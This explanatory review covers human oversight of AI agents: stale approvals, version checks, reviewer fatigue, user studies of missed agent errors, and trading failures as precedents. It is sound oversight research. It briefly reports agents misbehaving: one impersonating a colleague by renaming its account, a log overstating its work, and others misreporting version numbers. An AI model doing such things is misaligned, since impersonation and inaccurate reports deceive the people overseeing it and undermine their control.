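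None of the studies discussed here measures how often approvals go out of date while requests wait for a person. Lilienthal and Hong timed the gap between two tool calls, Jiang and colleagues timed the gap between looking at a page and clicking, and the newer experiments described below also leave out the wait for human review. Applying these results to human approval is therefore an inference. Longer waits almost certainly make more approvals go out of date, since a fact has more opportunity to change in forty minutes than in ten seconds, but a company would have to measure the size of the increase itself.

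*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. A senior underwriter reviews three ways in which a commercial property departs from the insurer's guidelines, and approves the policy. Before the agent puts the policy into force, an inspector reports a fourth departure. The underwriter had the authority to approve the policy and had read everything available at the time, but nobody with that authority has considered the property with all four departures.

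An approval system can preserve a request that has gone out of date. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, stores the complete request while someone decides, then resumes it with exactly the same parameters after approval. This prevents the agent from changing an approved request. But the listed steps don't include rechecking the facts, so the agent would still book the room that was free at 10:00. The design also lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits, and that work could change the facts behind its pending request.

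### Checking again at the moment of action

The most obvious remedy is for the agent to check the calendar again after the approval arrives, and to book the room only if it is still free. However long the request waited in the queue, the agent can then be wrong about whether the room is free only if that changes between the second check and the booking.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the moment between the second check and the write matters. They had agents propose sixteen kinds of database operation, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file, and changed the data before the operation took effect. When they forced a harmful change into that moment, every harmful write went through, just as it did with no check. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the second check. Without any check, the figure reached 66% in one busy setting.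 Checking again therefore prevents most accidental errors, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

A program can only check facts it has access to. Bhadane and colleagues have their software record every input that a decision used, and they warn that if one is missing from the record, an outdated approval will look valid. The software also can't respond to information it hasn't received. Suppose the manager approved the large room because an important client was coming. If the client phones a salesperson to cancel, nothing in the calendar changes, so the room will still be listed as free and the approval will look valid when the software checks again.

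Some facts are a matter of judgment, such as whether a meeting is still worth having. Only a person can recheck these, and doing so leaves a new gap between her second answer and the agent's action. The agent should therefore ask as late as possible and act as soon as she answers, which is hard to arrange if requests wait forty minutes in her queue.

### Tying an approval to a version of the data

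Software can also compare version numbers, as described earlier, and refuse an approval if the data behind it have changed. For the meeting room, the software would record the calendar entry's version number when the agent reads the entry, then compare it with the current number just before the booking. If the two numbers differ, the agent has to start again from the new data.

The software has to record the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the agent wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and it sometimes matched the number after the change. When the software kept its own record, there were no unsafe writes in the same test.

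Suppose an agent wants to release a set of data that has passed its quality check. A routine audit note and a failed repeat of the quality check both raise the version number, although only the failed check makes the release unsafe. Zheng and colleagues compared version numbers with a check of stated conditions, such as "the data have passed and nobody has released them yet". They tried each kind of check on 1,600 harmful and 1,600 harmless changes, and then on five hazards that the stated conditions did not cover:

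| What the software checks as it writes | Harmful changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Extra hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared counter for the test system | 0% | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| The version number of the record | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Stated conditions | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The condition check can catch only the hazards its listed conditions cover. Checking version numbers caught three of the five extra hazards without anyone having to anticipate them. It missed the other two, a new reference to a file and an exhausted quota, because they were in tables that neither the record's version number nor the shared counter covered. The percentages depend on the mix of changes Zheng and colleagues chose, so they don't predict how often a real company's approvals would fail.

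### Tasks that keep restarting

A version check can stop a task from ever finishing if the data change faster than people approve requests. Suppose each request takes 42 minutes from reading the calendar to attempting the booking, and changes arrive at random. If the approval depends only on Thursday's slot, which changes once every four hours on average, the agent needs about 1.2 rounds of approval on average. If it depends on a version number for the whole office calendar, which changes six times an hour on average, only 1.5% of approvals are still valid when the agent tries to book. The agent then needs an average of 67 rounds, which take 47 hours. The repeated requests also lengthen the manager's queue, making later approvals even more likely to go out of date before they are used.

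Tying the approval to fewer facts avoids most of this. Bhadane and colleagues tested this on five scripted cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. The software made 74 new evaluations and needlessly cancelled five approvals when any change to the case could cancel an approval, but made no new evaluations or needless cancellations when only changes to the recorded inputs counted. However, the software wouldn't accept an approval again after a changed value had returned to normal, so even a brief, corrected mistake in a relevant field requires a new approval.

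In the main test by Bhadane and colleagues, which used 42 scripted cases, 15 approvals became invalid before the action was complete. Software that never rechecked approvals missed all 15, while the version-bound design caught 14 in time and arranged compensation for the other, where the action had already taken effect. The design might also mean more work for people, as the number of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the rules and the cases, and the software they compared with had no means of rechecking. Two of the four researchers have addresses at a vendor, runctrl.ai. They say that a simpler check at the moment of action could have caught many of the same changes.

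A blocked agent may also keep trying the same action. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in cases where no second attempt could be safe. Agents told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried again after 48% of blocks. Agents told which condition had failed and the current value tried again after 1.6%. The software would have blocked these attempts too, but each one wastes time and, in a system with human approval, could add another request to the queue.

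### Making check and action one step

A booking system can remove the remaining gap between check and action by accepting a single command, "book this room if it is free". The database then checks and writes in one indivisible step, so nobody can take the room in between. The condition check in the table above worked this way, so it stopped the harmful changes that had got past a separate check.

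This only works for facts that the database can see and control during that step. Zheng and colleagues also tried a design that checked with a separate service whether the agent still had permission, then wrote to the database. In 9.1% of trials, someone withdrew the permission after the check and the write still went ahead. Facts in another table of the same database caused similar trouble. An agent was supposed to delete a file only if no job referred to it. Checking for references as part of the deletion worked if the reference was already there, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding one at the same time. The failures stopped only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything.

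Everyone who can change a relevant fact therefore has to follow the same procedure. A company can arrange this for its own calendar but not for other people's websites. Jiang and colleagues note that browsers offer no general way to freeze a page while an agent acts. They suggest that browsers could add a brief freeze, or a click that takes effect only if a stated condition still holds.

For an approval that takes 42 minutes, the equivalent of a lock is a provisional reservation. The agent reserves the room, asks the manager, and then confirms or cancels the reservation. This protects the slot during the wait, but nobody else can book that slot in the meantime, and the agent has acted before getting approval. If many agents are waiting for the same manager, the calendar could fill up with reservations for meetings that she later refuses.

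### Letting approvals expire

An approval with a time limit expires after a set period, such as fifteen minutes, whether or not anything has changed. This requires no list of relevant facts, so it offers some protection even against changes that no program can detect, such as the client's phone call. The protection is crude, because a fifteen-minute approval for a room remains valid even if someone else takes the room after five minutes, and it expires even if nobody else wants the room.

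As with the disk space earlier, the time limit should start when the agent last checked the facts, not when the request was approved. In the calendar example, a fifteen-minute limit would then expire before the manager opened the request. The agent would have to read the calendar again and rejoin the queue, and it would keep failing until the queue got shorter. Browser agents can get stuck the same way if a login code always expires before they finish typing it.

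An expiry date also works only if the software checks it at the moment of action. One of the five extra hazards in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The agent's task was to give someone access to a system, and the condition check allowed the action in all twenty trials because nobody had listed the expiry date as a condition.

A time limit on an approval doesn't stop an agent from using it twice before it expires. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, combine expiry with a limit of one use. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and a single attempt. If a company blocks a supplier after someone has approved the supplier's invoice, the approval no longer counts. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action can have any effect, and the approval stays used even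 if the program then crashes. This prevents a second payment when the agent tries again, but if the program crashes before the first payment goes through, someone has to approve the payment again.

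## What human reviewers catch in the time they have

A prompt approval based on current facts is still worth little if the reviewer overlooked the problem. The earlier cost model left open whether people miss more problems when they review more often. One view is that more checkpoints catch more errors, and the other is that beyond some point, routine checks use up the limited attention that reviewers need for dangerous cases.

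### The case for more checkpoints

Uncorrected errors tend to ruin long tasks. In an illustrative model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, each step of an error-free run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after an error has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. Without correction, only about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing. If each step also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten do.

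Real runs also contain plenty for a reviewer to find. In the 95 failed runs the study examined, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In most of these, no agent acted on the contradiction, though a person reading the record partway through could have.

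It is less clear whether a supervisor who looked in halfway through a run would have noticed the contrary evidence. A language model found it by reading each run in full, with the failure already known. The supervisor wouldn't know how the run would end, and successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions.

One of the study's examples shows how a supervisor could look and still miss the error. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, so a supervisor who looked every five minutes would have had four chances to step in. But each time, the latest entry would have shown an agent waiting for an answer, which looks normal. To catch the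 error, she would have had to scroll back and check who had received the question.

### Attention as a budget

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compares two programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends 500. Turan argues that the second may not be safer, because by the three-hundredth routine request the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". A reviewer with an hour a day for this work can spend twelve minutes on each of five requests, but only about seven seconds on each of 500.

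To study this trade-off, Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a software package. Most were deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

A language model then labelled the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

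kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In Turan's study, one model played three roles and judged whether actions were too risky. The roles' agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a score of 0.52 means they agreed in about 71% of comparisons. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Turan concludes that whether an action is too risky has no single correct answer. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these roles did, since one model played all three.

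Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. A program scores the risk of each action, sends the riskier ones to her and lets the rest run. She catches every dangerous action she reviews until she reaches her capacity. After that, each review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, she reaches that minimum after 65.

| Reviews before she starts to tire | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
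|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer only some of the actions works better than sending her all of them, but the best share is still large. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews at full attention, the best number is 80. The extra reviews help because even when exhausted she catches a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, and any that run unreviewed are missed. The last 45 actions contain too few dangerous ones to make up for how much reviewing them would tire her.

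Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The curve also doesn't include recovery, so the simulated reviewer would be just as tired if the 125 actions arrived over a month as if they arrived in one morning. The result is therefore a better argument against long unbroken queues of requests than against short review intervals with rest between them.

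How much people must review also depends on how well a system picks out the cases that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### What people miss when they look

Real reviewers miss a lot even without a long queue to tire them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

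In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt or correct the agent. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

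The participant whose pizza order went wrong had read the agent's log, which listed three added items, and believed it. The cart contained two.

The second study tested three kinds of summary of finished tasks. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

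Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the checklist, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the agent's ordinary record. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with each display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per task.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
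| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. On this evidence, the new display did not help people catch more errors.

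Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure such differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.18 for accuracy, which is below what researchers usually call a small effect, and 0.85 for confidence in wrong answers, which is large. Both estimates are very uncertain because the study had so few people. The 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy and from 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence.

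The checklist may have caused the false confidence. It put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser. This extra effort may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear in everyday use, when people put in less effort.

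Missing an error had little to do with hurrying. With the new display, people who accepted a wrong answer took 234 seconds on average, and people who rejected one took 230. A company that tracked only review time would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

Programmers make similar mistakes with code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant received some correct code, some with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and some with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily recognised the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others saw the evidence and misread it.

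For the agent that cleans customer records, a generic check might confirm that the database still opens and contains fewer duplicates than before. Repeating that check more often would not reveal the wrong merges, but looking up two customers who are known to share a name could. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence.

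Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed twelve regular users of AI about when they stop checking. One said they hand over the work once the system has proved it does a good job. Another doesn't read much of what an agent does unless something isn't working. A third became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These accounts fit Moray's prediction that people stop looking for events they rarely find. They also suggest that a visible failure can restore attention, though the interviews could not show for how long.

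### How often people step in

Most companies with agents in use seem to limit how long they run without human intervention. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. They surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The builders reported on their own systems, could skip any question, and came largely from the researchers' professional networks and related events. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

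Even when an agent is limited to ten steps, people may not review its work soon after it stops. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had agents that could work without someone waiting for the result. Some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers did little monitoring while an agent worked and mostly reviewed its work afterwards. They also tried to prevent problems by configuring the agent before giving it a task and by planning the work with it.

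Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

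People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

The product's default settings encourage the switch. By default, the agent asks for approval before every file change and command, so users can't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic now offers an automated check as a compromise between constant approval and none. In August 2026, the developer Simon Willison considered this an improvement because, in his view, asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make agents safe.

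Across Anthropic's wider customer base, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

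### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. A supervisor has to follow an agent's actions faster than she can read them while also doing her own work, and she starts to approve requests out of habit. She also gets less practice at the work the agent now does, which makes her less able to recognise a mistake or take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that as a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare case that needs her.

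Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. Mitchell and colleagues add that if tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make careful review even harder. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while people using an agent are expected to authorise actions. They accept that better tools would help, but point out that a clearer explanation still relies on the reader's judgement, and that no display eliminates fatigue. The false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports this reply. The last objection is that well-aligned agents will not need oversight.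 Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

The argument is plausible, but its long-term part has little direct support. Much of the evidence for declining skills comes from older kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, for example to write essays. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on self-reports and studies of developers' habits, and they call for more research on how judgement changes in different settings.

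In Anthropic's figures, experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt the agent more often. They may approve fewer because they have learned where to look, and the interruptions may show that they are still watching. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Among its own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

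These figures are encouraging, but they count interventions, not errors caught. A language model sorted the reasons people interrupted. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The rise from 5% to 9% may also partly reflect a change in how people supervise, since newcomers who are asked to approve every action can refuse one without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who had bad experiences may have left. For Anthropic's employees, the model and the product improved during those months, so better results don't show that people were supervising better.

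An interruption can also come too late to stop an irreversible step. Anthropic estimates that such steps make up only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take. For the record-cleaning agent, which takes 1,800 actions an hour, the same share would be about 14 an hour.

Both sides expect experienced users to approve fewer actions individually, so more statistics on automatic approval won't show which side is right. Mitchell and colleagues mention a more useful test, which is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Researchers could test the same people over several months, planting silent errors in a copy of the system so that the errors do no harm. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people will catch fewer errors as they gain experience with the agent and get worse at doing the task without it. If the reply is right, experienced users will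 catch at least as many serious errors as newcomers, and early enough to prevent damage.

The study would need to randomly assign people either to approve every action or to let the agent run and interrupt it. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only reflect careful people's preference for one method. Unlike a loss of skill, fatigue may pass after a night's sleep, and placing some errors early in a day's queue and others late would separate the two. It would also let researchers measure the curve that Turan assumed.

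Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. By a standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 200 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 40%. It would need more if each person reviewed several errors.

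## Automated trading as an earlier case of machines outrunning supervisors

Programs were trading on stock and futures exchanges faster than people could follow long before companies had AI agents. Exchanges keep a record of every order, so investigators can work out afterwards what a program did, when its supervisors noticed and what the delay cost. In one instructive failure, in August 2012, a firm's software traded out of control for 45 minutes. In another, in May 2010, programs that were mostly doing what their owners intended together drove prices down in under five minutes.

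### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm later settled a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

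SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

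When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after it had already filled the customers' orders. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

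Knight's technicians searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag were still arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

Rolling back is a common response to a bad update, but it is safe only if everything the old version depends on is unchanged. In this case, Knight had given the flag a new meaning since it last used Power Peg.

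### What more frequent review would have prevented

Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened. Between about 8:01 and 9:30 that morning, orders for early trading caused Knight's system to send staff 97 e-mails, about one every 55 seconds. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

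If Knight had assigned someone to read these e-mails every half hour, that person would have seen the first ones by about 8:30, with an hour left to find the missed server. That person would also have had to understand a message about a function Knight had not used for nine years. The SEC concludes only that a procedure for monitoring the messages could have prevented the losses.

A much slower review could also have worked. The mistake did no harm until flagged orders arrived, so a second technician could have checked the servers at any time between the faulty installation and the morning of August 1.

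Once trading began, more frequent reviews would have helped very little, because senior staff saw large positions building up at the open. But their monitoring tool didn't show the applicable limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account they were watching also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. They therefore spent nearly all of the 45 minutes judging the problem and acting on it. Knight had no procedure telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, and the SEC found that Knight needed one.

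The table shows roughly how much money a faster disconnection would have saved Knight. The estimates assume that SMARS traded at an even pace and that Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, whatever their size.

| SMARS disconnected after | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $150 million | $10 million |
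| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been smaller than this, because the failed repair later made the problem worse and Knight's own trading moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Still, the firm would have lost a large amount even if a supervisor had disconnected SMARS within a minute.

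Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but no software enforced it. If the positions built up at an even pace, the account would have passed that limit in under a second. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault even to someone who didn't understand Power Peg.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it left test data in a system after a weekend exercise and a trading desk offered prices based on that data on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders for different reasons. It also had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

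### Programs that react to one another

The crash of May 6, 2010 had no cause comparable to Knight's faulty installation. The SEC investigated it jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

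At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company set the program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company used manual trading and programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

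High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling to reduce their holdings. With few other buyers, their programs then passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The fund's program counted all this as volume. Under its 9% rule, 27,000 trades required about 2,400 more sales, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed only 200 contracts. The program's own sales had helped start the trading that now made it sell faster. This was agent-made change, but the program could not distinguish it from new demand.

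Between 2:32 and 2:45, the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net selling by investors of its kind. Starting at 2:41, the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the final drop of 12.75 points, or more than 1%, took about half a second.

More frequent review might have helped in this case. A supervisor who checked the fund's program every five minutes would have checked it at 2:42, when the price had been falling sharply for about a minute, and would have had roughly three minutes to stop the program before the price reached its low. A minimum price in the program's instructions could also have stopped it, without a supervisor having to act.

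### What the five-second pause did

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. The futures industry association FIA explains that the pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can submit new orders, which the exchange matches with the waiting stop-loss orders.

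Buying orders arrived during the five-second pause, which was too short for anyone to review what had happened. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that at first far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. The pause therefore seems to have worked without stopping the program that had started much of the trouble. This was a single event, and the price might have turned anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might not be enough in future.

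Pauses had a different effect on individual stocks. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. Around 2:45, many of these programs stopped at once. According to MarketWatch's summary, staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether their firms were within their risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms returned to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many others withdrew from the market.

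Sell orders kept arriving when few buyers were left. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values, some at a penny a share and others at as much as $100,000. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal. Someone who checked prices only at 2:30 and 3:00 could have missed the worst of the crash.

Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the firms' pauses removed buyers and left sellers in the market. The exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped all trading in the E-Mini.

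### Price limits and checks before an order

The 2010 crash didn't trigger the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt stock trading after a very large general fall. Within weeks, the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. The SEC extended the trial to more stocks that September.

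In 2012, the SEC approved a more flexible system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent price. If the price reaches the edge of the band, trading can continue within the band, but it pauses if the price stays at the edge. The SEC made the system permanent in April 2019.

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds preset financial limits, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

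This rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule. The staff hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

In 2026, regulators are extending these protections to overnight trading. According to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026), five exchanges have conditional approval to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, and expect to start by December 6. The SEC has approved price bands for these hours, to be introduced in phases. Supervision may be harder to extend, since programs trade as fast at night as during the day but people may take much longer to respond. Mondaq's *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026) advises brokers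 to test whether their incident response works while the staff who normally handle it are asleep, and warns that alarm thresholds set for daytime trading may be meaningless at night.

### Do the pauses work?

The exchanges that operate the price bands believe the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. Their own evaluation, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need to adjust the bands for 2025. This is modest evidence because the bands prevent trades at extreme prices by design. The absence of such trades doesn't show whether prices would have recovered without the bands, or whether the bands made trading worse in some other way.

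A common objection to trading pauses is that people rush to trade before one they expect. Suppose a stock has fallen by 8% and trading will stop at 10%. An investor who had planned to sell that afternoon may sell now, in case she can't sell a few minutes later. If enough investors do the same, their selling causes the pause. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The effect is hard to measure, because bad news can also make prices fall faster as they approach a limit. Researchers would need to compare falls in stocks close to a limit with similar falls in stocks far from one.

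The incentive to rush also depends on the kind of pause. A five-second wait matters little to most investors, so they have less reason to sell early than if they expected a five-minute wait. Price bands may weaken the incentive too, since trading can continue without a pause if buyers appear at a permitted price.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, roughly 3,000 times the pace of the record-cleaning agent. A supervisor who stops that agent within a minute limits it to 30 actions, so a single agent of this kind doesn't need controls as fast as an exchange's. A large group might, because Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents would together take 15,000 actions a second at the same pace.

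Comparing a program's inputs with its outputs also makes sense for agents. If the supervisor asks for 200 corrections and the agent makes 20,000, software can stop it before anyone knows why it made so many. But this check wouldn't catch an agent that makes 200 corrections and gets half wrong.

Exchanges can detect more problems because every trade has a price, which software can compare with the price a minute earlier. A customer database has no equivalent number that drops when an agent merges the records of two different people called Maria Schmidt. Even in markets, relying on a single number can cause errors, as it did when the fund's program relied on volume.

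An exchange can also halt everyone who trades on it. A company can stop its own agents, but usually not those of its customers and suppliers. Stopping only some of them can cause new problems, as happened when trading firms withdrew in 2010. If the record-cleaning agent stops halfway through a merge while a billing agent keeps running, the billing agent may send invoices based on half-merged records.

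Exchanges can also cancel some trades. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled those at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price still bore the loss. The possibility of cancellation had made trading firms more reluctant to buy during the crash. A firm that buys shares from one trader and sells them to another is left owing shares if an exchange cancels only the purchase. The same problem arises when agents build on one another's work. If one agent cancels a customer's old delivery because another has booked a new one, and a supervisor then reverses only the booking, the customer gets no delivery.

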